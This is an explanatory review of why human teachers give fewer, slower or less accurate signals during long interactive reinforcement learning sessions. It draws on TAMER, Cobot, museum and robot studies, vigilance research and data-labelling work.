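# Teacher fatigue, inattention and shrinking feedback in long interactive training sessions

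## How live teaching works and why a teacher may fall silent

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person trains a computer program or robot by watching it act and responding to what it does. The program or robot is called the agent, its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and the person is the teacher. During an interactive training session, the teacher gives feedback while the agent acts and learns. People have trained Tetris programs, small wheeled robots and robot arms in this way. The method suits teachers who cannot program, but it needs someone who keeps watching, and most of its algorithms are designed on the assumption that the teacher is paying attention. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) say in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* that continuous supervision is unlikely when a robot has to learn over long periods. *Pref-GUIDE*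 (2025), a newer method for learning from live ratings, makes the same criticism of earlier methods.

A session runs as a loop. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and carries it out. The teacher sees the result and may send a signal, such as a key press or a spoken "good". The agent adjusts its policy and observes again. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) uses this loop to describe many algorithms, which vary mainly in what the signal changes: the agent's rewards, its policy, its choice of what to try next, or its estimates of future reward.

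During live teaching, the agent rarely waits for feedback before acting again. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual lag of human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in that study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it made about 6 to 24 more decisions before a signal about any one of them could arrive. A silence is a step on which the agent acts but receives no signal, and the feedback rate is the share of actions that receive one. The teacher's attention state is whether the teacher was watching at a given step, which the agent often cannot observe.

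### What each kind of feedback asks of the teacher

Evaluative feedback tells the agent how good an action was, and the agent must find a better one itself. The teacher only has to watch, judge and press a key. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argue that judging how well a task is performed takes less thought than performing it, though they offer this as intuition and did not measure it.

To give advice, the teacher names the action the agent should take, so the teacher must know the right action and express it in a form the agent can use. Knox and Stone point out that a teacher can often see that something went badly but can't say why, which makes advice hard to give.

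A teacher makes a correction by stepping in and changing what the agent is doing. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people took hold of a moving robot arm and pushed it towards the right hole. They had to spot the error before the arm arrived. The researchers accepted only volunteers who could stand for up to an hour.

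In comparison feedback, the teacher chooses between two or more stretches of behaviour. The teacher doesn't have to invent a score, but comparing many candidates takes time. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues note in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025) that this kind of feedback also works poorly when all the options are bad. Their example is a person wearing a powered exoskeleton who has to say which of two uncomfortable gaits is better.

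The easiest feedback to give may not make for the least tiring session. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a user study by Krening and Feigh in which giving advice took less training time than giving good-or-bad verdicts, and people had a better experience. Each verdict carries little information, so the teacher has to give many of them.

Who starts the exchange also affects whether the agent can detect a missing response. The agent usually requests comparisons by asking a question, so it can at least tell when an answer is missing. With evaluative feedback, the teacher normally decides when to speak, so the agent has no unanswered question to show that feedback is missing.

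### TAMER

The standard example of learning from evaluative feedback is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Knox and Stone introduced it in 2008 for Tetris and extended it to faster tasks in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

TAMER assumes that the teacher has some function H(s, a), which gives the signal the teacher would send if the agent took action a in state s. The agent cannot see H, so it learns an approximation, Ĥ. At each step it computes Ĥ(s, a) for every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. When a signal h arrives, the agent compares it with what Ĥ predicted and moves the weights of the model a little way towards the signal:

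new weight = old weight + step size × (h − predicted signal) × feature value

Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for putting a cup on the top shelf, and the teacher sends +1, so the error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.1 and a single feature whose value is 1, the prediction rises to 0.28, and the agent becomes slightly more likely to choose that shelf. Punishment lowers the prediction in the same way. Repeated punishment pushes the prediction for a bad action below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone found that this produced enough exploration for their tasks, so exploration depended on the teacher continuing to respond.

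In Knox and Stone's Tetris, which ran at less than one action per second, it was clear which move a signal referred to. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label single actions. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over recent steps. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the teacher's delay, and each step receives credit equal to the probability that the teacher was responding to it. For Mountain Car, they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

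Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function written in code instead of a teacher. The agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less, and has to work out which of its past actions led to a reward that may come much later. TAMER uses only the next signal, on the assumption that the teacher has already considered the consequences. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as reward replacement, meaning that predicted human feedback replaces the task's own reward.

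In long sessions, the main difference between a coded reward and a human teacher is that the teacher can tire. The coded reward in Mountain Car is −1 for every time step, from the first to the millionth. A zero from a person can't always be treated as a measurement, as a zero from a coded reward can, because it may only mean that the person didn't press a key.

The Tetris results show that human feedback can train an agent quickly, but a coded score can train it much further. Agents with human teachers cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, when the autonomous methods in the comparison cleared five or fewer. A genetic algorithm with a coded score cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, but only after 3,000 games. Most of the human teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game.

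### Seven reasons for one silence

Those Tetris teachers told the researchers that they stopped because they did not think they could make the agent play any better. An agent gets no such explanation during training. Knox and Stone had it skip the update whenever the signal was zero, because the teacher "may not be paying attention" or might have left, satisfied with the result. Later algorithms try to extract information from silence, which is difficult because teachers fall silent for very different reasons.

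*Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to put away dishes. The robot shelves four cups and gets feedback on each. The person then turns to the sink and misses the robot's first attempt to shelve a plate. The robot's record shows the attempt but no feedback. The person was distracted, but at least six other causes would leave the same record.

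A silent teacher may have been watching and been satisfied. The robot put the plate in the right place and seemed to have learned the task, so another "good" felt unnecessary. In that case the robot should keep the behaviour, perhaps with slightly more confidence. Teachers may also taper their praise on purpose. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a strategy of "diminishing returns", in which praise for a good action shrinks as the agent adopts it. They see this as an advantage because it relieves the teacher of constant work.

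Or the teacher saw the plate go on the wrong shelf and withheld praise, as a dog trainer withholds a treat. The agent should then lower its estimate of the action, which is the opposite update. This kind of teaching is common. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted 227 online training sessions by whether correct and incorrect actions received an explicit response more than half the time. In 125 sessions the teacher was reward-focused, usually praising correct actions and staying silent on wrong ones. In 93 the teacher usually responded to both, in 6 the teacher mostly punished errors and stayed silent on correct actions, and in 3 the teacher rarely responded to either. These were short lessons with a virtual agent, so the proportions may not carry over to a kitchen. If a reward-focused teacher also praised less over time,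 silence would mean disapproval early in the session and contentment later.

When the teacher is distracted or absent, the robot should not update, because the teacher formed no opinion of the plate. It could usefully try the plate again when someone is looking. According to Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, earlier methods treated an absent teacher the same way as one who watched in silence. Distraction can arise in ordinary circumstances, because teaching is often a side job. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people sort crates in virtual reality while also rating how much distance a robot kept from others. Of the 48 who completed the session, which lasted at most 15 minutes, four gave no ratings. A participant could leave no ratings because they were busy, were content with the robot, or forgot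 about the button. Absence differs from distraction mainly in how long it lasts. A teacher who glances at the sink misses one plate, while a teacher who goes home leaves the robot without feedback for the rest of its training.

A tired teacher may have seen the plate and even formed a view, but not made the effort to send it. The missing signal is then no evidence about the plate, but later signals may deserve less trust and the session may need a pause. Fatigue is hard to establish as the cause of silence. MacGlashan and colleagues observe that either fatigue or a response to the agent's improvement could produce the falling feedback rates that earlier researchers had seen.

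Boredom and habituation, in which a person responds less to something that keeps repeating, would call for much the same caution, though a change of task might revive a bored teacher sooner than a rest would. There is little direct evidence. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants rated fatigue and habituation at only 1.69 out of 5 after repeated trials with a robot. But they were working with the robot on a task, which is more varied than judging its every move, and the score combines boredom with fatigue and frustration.

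Finally, the teacher may be unsure, because the plate is still in the gripper and might yet end up in the right place. This silence doesn't justify an update, and a question from the robot would help. Wang and colleagues found something close to this in an experiment in which 60 people each supervised 64 placements. People let 11.3% of the coming failures go uncorrected when the robot was usually wrong, and 2.8% when it was usually right. The researchers had expected people to miss more errors by a good robot because they trusted it. They suggest that people gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt and waited until failure was certain. Fatigue is a poor explanation for these results, because people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

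### Fewer, slower and less accurate signals

Besides stopping entirely, a teacher's signals can become fewer, slower or less accurate, and each of these changes harms learning differently in an agent like TAMER.

When a teacher gives less feedback, TAMER makes fewer updates and learns more slowly, but nothing false enters the model. This drop in feedback is well documented. In one TAMER experiment, reported in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), feedback rose early in training and then fell steeply. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) models the decline in simulated teachers with separate settings for the probability that the teacher responds at any given step and the step at which the teacher leaves for good.

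Slower signals do more damage, because the agent attaches them to the wrong actions. Arakawa and colleagues note that delay probably varies with the teacher's concentration. The Mountain Car version of TAMER gives no credit to actions more than 0.6 seconds before the signal. If a flagging teacher takes 0.8 seconds to praise a good push, the praise goes to later actions that the teacher was not judging. In simulations, Arakawa and colleagues found that delayed feedback could make existing algorithms perform worse than no feedback if the algorithms treated each signal as immediate.

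Less accurate signals put errors straight into the model, and sending more of them does not help. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) used artificial teachers to vary how often advice came and how consistently sensible it was. Consistency affected the learner's reward more than frequency did. More frequent advice added little, and when the advice was poor, more of it made results slightly worse. Artificial teachers do not tire, so the experiment shows the effect of inaccuracy but not whether long sessions cause it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which concerns systems that share decisions between a person and a machine, assumes that long sessions do reduce accuracy. Its simulated expert improves at first, then makes more and more mistakes as the workload grows.

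The quality of signals can fall as their number rises. Coroiu and colleagues let half of their crate sorters rate the robot whenever they liked and prompted the rest after every third crate. Prompted people gave 9.22 ratings on average, compared with 5.24 from the others, and reported no clear increase in mental load. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones, and the prompted ratings matched people's later reports of how safe they had felt much less closely. The prompt itself may explain part of this difference. It appeared just as the robot finished a delivery and asked whether the robot had kept "sufficient" distance, when a built-in safety stop had already ruled out collisions.

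## How the amount of feedback falls during training

The expectation that teachers give less feedback as training goes on comes largely from Cobot, a software agent that learned from its users' rewards and punishments for five months in 2000. Later experiments lasted only minutes, and feedback fell in some and rose in others. Tiredness is only one of several possible causes of a decline.

### Cobot's five months in a chat room

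*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent of the same name that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world whose users talk and act by typing commands. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up a topic in one of four ways, start either of two kinds of "roll call" (a word game in which users declare that they share some feeling), remark on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also treated a hug as mild praise and a spank as mild punishment.

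Different users wanted different things, so Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and chose its actions by mixing the policies of the users present.

Between 10 May and 10 October, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about 5%. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 responded 20 times or fewer, and only 15 responded 50 times or more. The most active teacher, User M, responded to 594 actions. Another dedicated teacher, User S, responded to 69.

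Researchers usually judge reinforcement learning by whether the average reward rises, but Cobot's fell. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, also averaged the rewards and punishments without regard to sign, and that average fell too, both for all users together and for Users M and S individually. Cobot was therefore getting less feedback of any kind, so the drop in average reward need not mean that users increasingly disapproved. Because each point on the curve averages all the feedback up to that time, a falling curve understates how sparse the latest feedback had become.

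Meanwhile Cobot had learned what User M liked. Its policy for M chose roll calls 99% of the time, compared with about 11% if it had picked among the nine actions at random. The policy's ranking of the actions agreed almost perfectly with M's rewards, and Cobot shifted strongly towards roll calls whenever M was in the Living Room. The policy for User S also matched the feedback but was less extreme, choosing social remarks 38% of the time.

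Average reward can fall while the policy improves because the average counts every action without feedback as zero. Suppose a user gives +1 to 20 of Cobot's first 100 actions. Cobot learns what she likes and does it almost every time, so she rewards only 5 of the next 100. The average reward drops from 0.20 to 0.05, although Cobot is now doing what she wants. A coded reward function would have rewarded every good action, and the average would have risen.

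Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. The first is that users' tastes changed. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, and a feature that amused them at first could later annoy them, though the researchers found this hard to quantify. The second is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. The researchers regard Users M and S as strong evidence for the second explanation.

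The evidence is suggestive, but a log of commands doesn't record why someone stopped typing them. If the averages for M and S include actions that Cobot took while they were offline, visiting less often would also have lowered those averages. Satisfaction is a poor explanation for most of the other users, whose learned policies stayed close to random, partly because they had given Cobot so little to learn from. Most of them seem to have lost interest before Cobot could adapt to them.

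Tiredness from teaching is an even less likely cause. User M gave 594 responses over five months, an average of fewer than four a day. M may have grown bored with Cobot, but typing four short commands a day would tire few people.

### Shorter sessions

Cobot's users came and went as they pleased. The pattern of feedback can be quite different in a laboratory session, where a teacher works with one agent on one task.

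Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Participants used the mouse to send rewards and punishments, continued for as long as they thought necessary, and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie then baked without them. They gave 0.77 rewards or punishments per action on average, and the ratio rose over the first three quarters of the session. The researchers had expected feedback to decline because of the Cobot results. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. This could take a while, because Sophie's progress mostly showed when it restarted the task after a failure.

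These results don't necessarily conflict with Cobot's. Sophie's teachers decided when to finish, so a satisfied teacher could end the session instead of continuing without giving feedback. The reported trend also leaves out the final quarter, where satisfaction would be most likely to show.

Feedback about specific objects did decline. Participants could click on an object, such as the bowl, to show that a reward was about it, but the learning algorithm ignored this information. Many people tried the feature early on but later stopped using it, and several told the researchers that it did not seem to be working. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, suggest that people may abandon punishment for the same reason, because the agent shows no immediate reaction to it. Teachers may therefore stop sending a signal that appears to do nothing, even if they are neither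 tired nor satisfied.

*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) looked more directly at whether people give less feedback once they think an agent has learned enough. Participants watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and pressed one key to praise a move and another to criticise it. The researchers told 27 people that the agent was learning from them, and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning. In fact, the researchers used both groups' feedback to train agents.

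The researchers mainly predicted that the teachers would be content with reasonably good play and sharply reduce their feedback once they saw it, which might leave their agents worse trained. People who thought they were critiquing a recording would have no such reason to stop. Some of the researchers suspected instead that people who knew they were teaching would be more engaged and give more feedback.

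The data supported neither idea. Over 720 moves, analyzed in nine blocks of 80, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how that frequency changed from block to block. Their agents ended up about equally good at Tetris. Because a study with too few participants can miss a real difference, the researchers calculated Bayes factors. Here a Bayes factor gives the odds that there is no difference rather than one within a range of possible differences, if both were equally likely beforehand. The Bayes factor was 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for the agents' final performance. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence, in this case that the groups did not differ.

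This counts against the idea that people give less feedback because they know they are teaching and can see that the lesson has worked. It doesn't show whether feedback declined, because the reported tests only compare the two groups and would give the same result whether feedback fell equally in both or stayed steady in both.

The instructions may also have kept feedback high. The researchers told participants to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, which sounds like a request to judge every move. Participants responded so often that in the next experiment the researchers asked for feedback only when people felt it was necessary. The feedback rate was then lower in an almost identical condition. A low rate can therefore reflect how a teacher understands the task.

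The clearest decline in feedback within a session comes from a study at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. For *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) recruited 561 visitors (209 adults and 352 children) to train TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario Bros. Up to four relatives or friends trained in the same room, each with their own agent. Sessions lasted 15 minutes, but participants could leave early.

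In *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016) counted how many of every 200 steps received feedback. The number rose early in training and then dropped dramatically. This happened in all four versions of the museum experiment, including two with a leaderboard showing how everyone else's agent was doing. The paper also says that people give "copious feedback early in training but very sparsely thereafter", a summary that is often repeated. But that summary describes earlier TAMER studies and rests on two sources, one of which, the Tetris paper by Knox and colleagues, reports no test of whether feedback declines. The counts from the museum experiment are better evidence of the decline.

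Teachers at the museum may have given less feedback over time because they were satisfied with their agents, which learned the basics quickly. Running to the right is easy to teach, and it finishes a level and earns 100 points, far more than anything else in the game. But *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a later analysis of the same experiment, reports that the agents' scores rose fast and then fell in the middle of training. The researchers noticed that after a while people moved on to harder lessons, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points and required Mario to unlearn some of its running. Those teachers had set themselves a new goal and their agents' scores were falling, so they had not simply seen a good agent and relaxed.

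Tiredness is also more plausible here than it was for Cobot. The analysis of teachers' faces used 207,097 key presses, roughly 400 per person, or about one every two seconds in a session of at most 15 minutes. Pressing keys at that pace while following a fast game takes effort. However, 15 minutes is not long, and many of the teachers were children, who may have become bored before they became tired.

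### Recent robot studies

Long sessions matter most in robot learning, but recent studies offer little data on how often people give feedback from one minute to the next. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) comes closest. It follows people who taught a robot and received reports on how the teaching was going. One group's reports covered the robot's performance, while the other's also took account of mental model mismatch, the gap between what a teacher believes the robot has learned and what it has learned. After a first positive report, 47.0% of the performance group and 54.4% of the mismatch group continued teaching. After a fifth positive report, the figures were 26.5% and 29.1%.

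Satisfaction could explain the fall in feedback, since a teacher who has heard five times that the robot is doing well has good reason to stop. Tiredness could explain it equally well, because the fifth good report also came after the most teaching. Comparing these teachers with others who had received five bad reports would help distinguish the two explanations.

In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), nurses, therapists and family members who look after older adults teach a pair of robot arms during up to three visits. The researchers compare people's reported workload and trust in the robot. Such ratings could show that teaching is a strain, but not when someone stopped responding. In the crate-sorting study by Coroiu and colleagues, people who rated the robot whenever they liked gave about five ratings each, too few to show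 much of a trend for any one person.

People in the robot-arm experiment by Wang and colleagues missed fewer corrections in the second half, contrary to the usual expectation. But each correction prevented a visible failure, and preventing failures probably holds a teacher's attention better than praising a robot that is already doing well.

### Does a falling count mean fatigue?

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi discuss falling feedback under the heading of user fatigue, citing three works, including the Cobot and Tetris papers, for the observation that people give less feedback over time. Neither of those two papers supports fatigue as the cause. Cobot's researchers attributed the drop to changing tastes and satisfied users, and the Tetris tests compared people who thought they were teaching with people who did not. Elsewhere in the survey, they cite the longer Cobot paper for the claim that people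 stop giving feedback once the agent has learned the task. They therefore use one experiment as evidence for two different causes, although its feedback counts can't distinguish between them.

The amount of feedback can fall even if the teacher stays equally attentive. If a punishment-focused teacher punishes every error and ignores everything else, the feedback rate drops from 40% to 5% when the agent's error rate does. Over the same period, a reward-focused teacher who praised every correct action would go from giving feedback 60% of the time to 95%. The agent's improvement could therefore be mistaken for fatigue in the first teacher and new enthusiasm in the second. Feedback also falls when teachers deliberately taper their praise, and MacGlashan and colleagues point out that tapering spares the teacher from having to declare at some point that training is over.

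Fatigue therefore has to be shown with separate evidence. Slower responses or less accurate judgements would help, particularly if they improved after a break. These studies don't show that fatigue is rare, because most of the sessions were short and Cobot's users could leave at any time, so fatigue had little chance to develop. They provide little evidence about people who have to supervise a robot for a whole afternoon.

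### Holding the agent's quality constant

Teachers may give less feedback as a session goes on because they are tired or because they are satisfied with the agent's progress. In most live training, the agent improves as the teacher tires, so both causes reduce feedback at the same time. The simplest way to separate them is to stop the agent from improving. If it makes the same share of mistakes in the last ten minutes as in the first ten, a drop in feedback can't be a response to its progress.

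Researchers could test how much of a decline in feedback depends on seeing the agent improve by running the same lesson with and without learning during the session. In the version without it, they would record the feedback but not let the agent learn from it until the session is over. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, call the link between teaching and learning "coupling" and say its effects on teaching are still unclear.

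The drawback is that an agent that never improves discourages its teachers. The first TAMER teachers stopped when they thought the agent could make no further progress, and people whose feedback changed nothing would reach that point sooner. Telling participants that they are judging recordings would largely avoid the problem, because nobody expects a recording to learn. The Tetris experiment is some evidence that this wouldn't distort the results, since people who believed they were watching a recording gave feedback about as often as people who knew they were teaching.

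A stronger version would also vary the order, with half the participants judging 30 minutes of poor play followed by 30 minutes of good play, and the other half the reverse. If both groups respond less in the second half-hour, the likely cause is time, but if both respond less to good play, the likely cause is the agent's quality. In the second case, comparing praise with punishment would show whether people had relaxed or had fewer errors to punish. To tell tiredness from boredom, the researchers could give some people a rest halfway through and others a new game, since a rest should help more if people are tired and a new game should help more if they are bored.

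Researchers can also apply this logic to a live agent. In a second Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues made some agents play worse whenever their teacher's feedback dropped off. To tell whether people were reacting to that link or just to bad play, they paired, or "yoked", each of these teachers with someone in another group, whose agent got worse when the first teacher's feedback dropped off. In a study of fatigue, a fresh teacher and one who had already worked for an hour could each watch an agent whose mistakes followed the same schedule. Any difference in their feedback would then have to come from the hour of work.

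No published study appears to have done this for praise and punishment over a long session. The agents in the Cobot, Sophie, Tetris and museum experiments all changed as people taught them. Wang and colleagues came closest, by varying how often the robot was right, but they studied corrections rather than praise and punishment.

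## How a tired teacher's judgements change

No study appears to have tracked both the speed and the accuracy of a teacher's feedback through a long live training session. The closest evidence comes from experiments on people who watch for rare events and studies of people who label data over hours or weeks. In both, people's judgements change over time, though not always for the worse.

### The vigilance decrement

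During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they had been on watch. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the problem in 1943. In his "clock test", observers spent two hours watching a hand move round a dial in regular steps and reported its rare double steps. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

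Psychologists call this decline in detection during a watch the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still dispute its cause.

Watchers also slow down. In 1978 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reported that 52 people doing a two-hour simulated radar task took longer and longer to notice changes on the screen. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of such work and describes an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both the misses and the slowing. Mackworth found that he could restore his observers' performance with a telephone call, a half-hour break or news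 of how well they were doing, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

### Failing to see and declining to report

A watcher who reports fewer events may be seeing less or may have become more reluctant to report. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, which are reports of events that didn't happen. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the watcher tells real events from ordinary ones:

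d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The criterion is how much evidence the watcher requires before reporting anything.

Suppose an observer reports 84% of the double jumps and wrongly reports 16% of the single jumps as double, so that d′ is 2. An hour later the figures are 69% and 7%. The observer now misses twice as many double jumps, but d′ is still about 2 because false alarms have also fallen. The observer's criterion has become stricter, but sensitivity has barely changed. If false alarms had stayed at 16%, d′ would have dropped to 1.5, a real loss of sensitivity.

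Researchers have argued since 1963 about which of these changes causes the decrement. Reviews in the 1970s mostly favoured a stricter criterion, but in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity usually fell too. Critics replied that watchers in many experiments make almost no false alarms. A false-alarm rate near zero can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion then looks like lost sensitivity. Lapses also complicate the measurements, because someone who looks away or daydreams reports nothing for a while. When researchers reanalysed one large data set and allowed for lapses, the evidence for lost sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts but think rejecting all of them is unwarranted.

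An agent should respond differently to each of these changes. A teacher with a stricter criterion still recognises errors but punishes only the blatant ones, so silence after a small error means the teacher judged it too minor to punish. During a lapse, silence gives the agent no information about its action. A teacher who has lost sensitivity gives wrong signals more often, so the agent should trust those signals less. The criterion can also become stricter without tiredness. One well-supported explanation is that people begin a watch expecting more events than occur, and report fewer as they learn how rare the events are.

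### How closely a training session resembles a radar watch

Teaching most resembles a vigilance task late in training, for a teacher who mainly punishes errors. Observers in several classic experiments had about 30 events an hour to detect. An agent that acts once a second and is wrong 1% of the time makes 36 errors an hour. Agents also act quickly, and observers respond more slowly and less accurately when ordinary events come at a fast rate, and detect fewer events when the timing is irregular. Usually nobody tells the teacher about missed errors, although such information helped Mackworth's observers.

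A reward-focused teacher has to keep responding, unlike someone watching a radar screen, who waits for a blip. Many errors also last longer than a blip. A plate on the wrong shelf is still there when the teacher looks up. Teaching is also more varied than watching a clock hand, although it isn't clear how much that helps. In one experiment, observers monitored three displays at once, and their performance began to decline almost immediately. In others, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed a fair number of events throughout.

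The best counter-evidence comes from skilled work outside the laboratory. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the decisions of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout, even after examining 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Pairs of experts had examined many of the same cases in opposite orders, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain the trend.

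These experts seem to have tightened their criterion, which did no measurable harm because they had been recalling so many healthy women. They also chose their own pace and breaks. A person teaching a live agent often can't choose either, since the agent acts again whether or not the teacher has finished judging its last action. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), people labelled an agent's moves in a game. Of those who had 1.5 seconds per move, 64% thought one second would make their labels less accurate, and 69% thought it would be a greater mental burden. They considered 1.5 to 3 seconds comfortable. But these are people's own estimates, and they concern the game's speed rather than the session's length.

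Evidence from live sessions is limited. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) plots when people rewarded a robot arm, and feedback dropped noticeably during part of the run, but the timing of a reward doesn't show whether the arm deserved it. Wang and colleagues measured missed corrections and found improvement during the session, but this doesn't rule out tiredness, because their participants may still have been learning the task.

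### Evidence from labelling work

Labelling text or images is closer to teaching than watching a radar screen is, because annotators judge every item. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native Setswana speakers, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May, and the software recorded the time of every label.

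Agreement between the students fell steeply. The researchers measured it with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and the largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. With five possible labels, this means two students agreed on roughly 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

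The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign of "autopilot" labelling. The change is small, though. If careful annotators had labelled the tweets in random order, the overall mix of positive, negative and neutral labels would have produced runs averaging about 1.6. A somewhat more uneven mix of tweets in the later batches could explain part of the increase.

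The strongest predictor of disagreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Working faster did not explain the disagreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but mostly early on, while agreement was still high.

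This gap is hard to interpret. The students' labels were closest together in time in the early batches, so the time between them grew along with everything else that changed during the project. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other may also have been in the same room and could have talked, even though they could not see each other's labels. Later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and approaching exams, which the researchers think made the students spread their work over more days. Boredom, tiredness, coursework pressure and the students' slowly diverging ideas of what "neutral" means would all lower agreement, and these causes are very hard to separate with only three annotators.

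The size of any fatigue effect on labelling is still uncertain. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and fatigue, but the paper uses an assumed loss of performance because no measured figure was available.

Findings on annotators apply only in part to live teachers. They make it reasonable to expect that a teacher's judgements will drift, and they suggest signs to look for, such as long runs of the same response. They don't show how soon drift will begin in a live session or how large it will be. The students' project lasted ten weeks, not one afternoon, and they could stop whenever they liked. A mistaken reward also changes what an agent does next, and so what the teacher has to judge, whereas a mistaken label leaves the tweet unchanged. Most live agents have only one teacher, so agreement between teachers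 can't be measured with kappa.

### Why more labels don't always help

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to collect more and average them. Whether that works depends on the kind of error.

Averaging works best on random error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models people who choose the better of two answers from a language model and who may be careless, for example because they are exhausted. In the model, an annotator either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin. The same model could also describe a teacher responding to an agent that has put a plate on the wrong shelf, which a careful teacher would punish with −1. If 60% of responses are coin flips between +1 and −1, those flips average out to zero, and the overall average settles at −0.4. The signal is weaker but still negative, and each extra response adds to the evidence that the shelf was wrong.

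Now suppose the careless teacher always presses "good" instead of flipping a coin. The average becomes 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (+1) = +0.2. The agent learns that the wrong shelf is right, and more responses only make it more confident. Asking the teacher to judge the same moment twice would reveal coin-flipping but not this habit, because a teacher who always presses the same key would give the same answer both times.

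Late feedback can consistently mislead an agent. If a robot always closes the cupboard after shelving a plate, praise for the shelving that comes a second late will be credited to closing the cupboard every time. The damage is smaller when the next action varies, because the late praise is spread over many actions.

A teacher's standard for "good" can shift even while the teacher pays attention and responds on time. For example, a teacher might praise the agent early in the session for putting a cup anywhere on the right shelf, but later only if the cup is in line with the others. Averaging all the responses then gives a standard that the teacher never held. Sometimes the shift is deliberate, as when a teacher expects more because the agent has improved.

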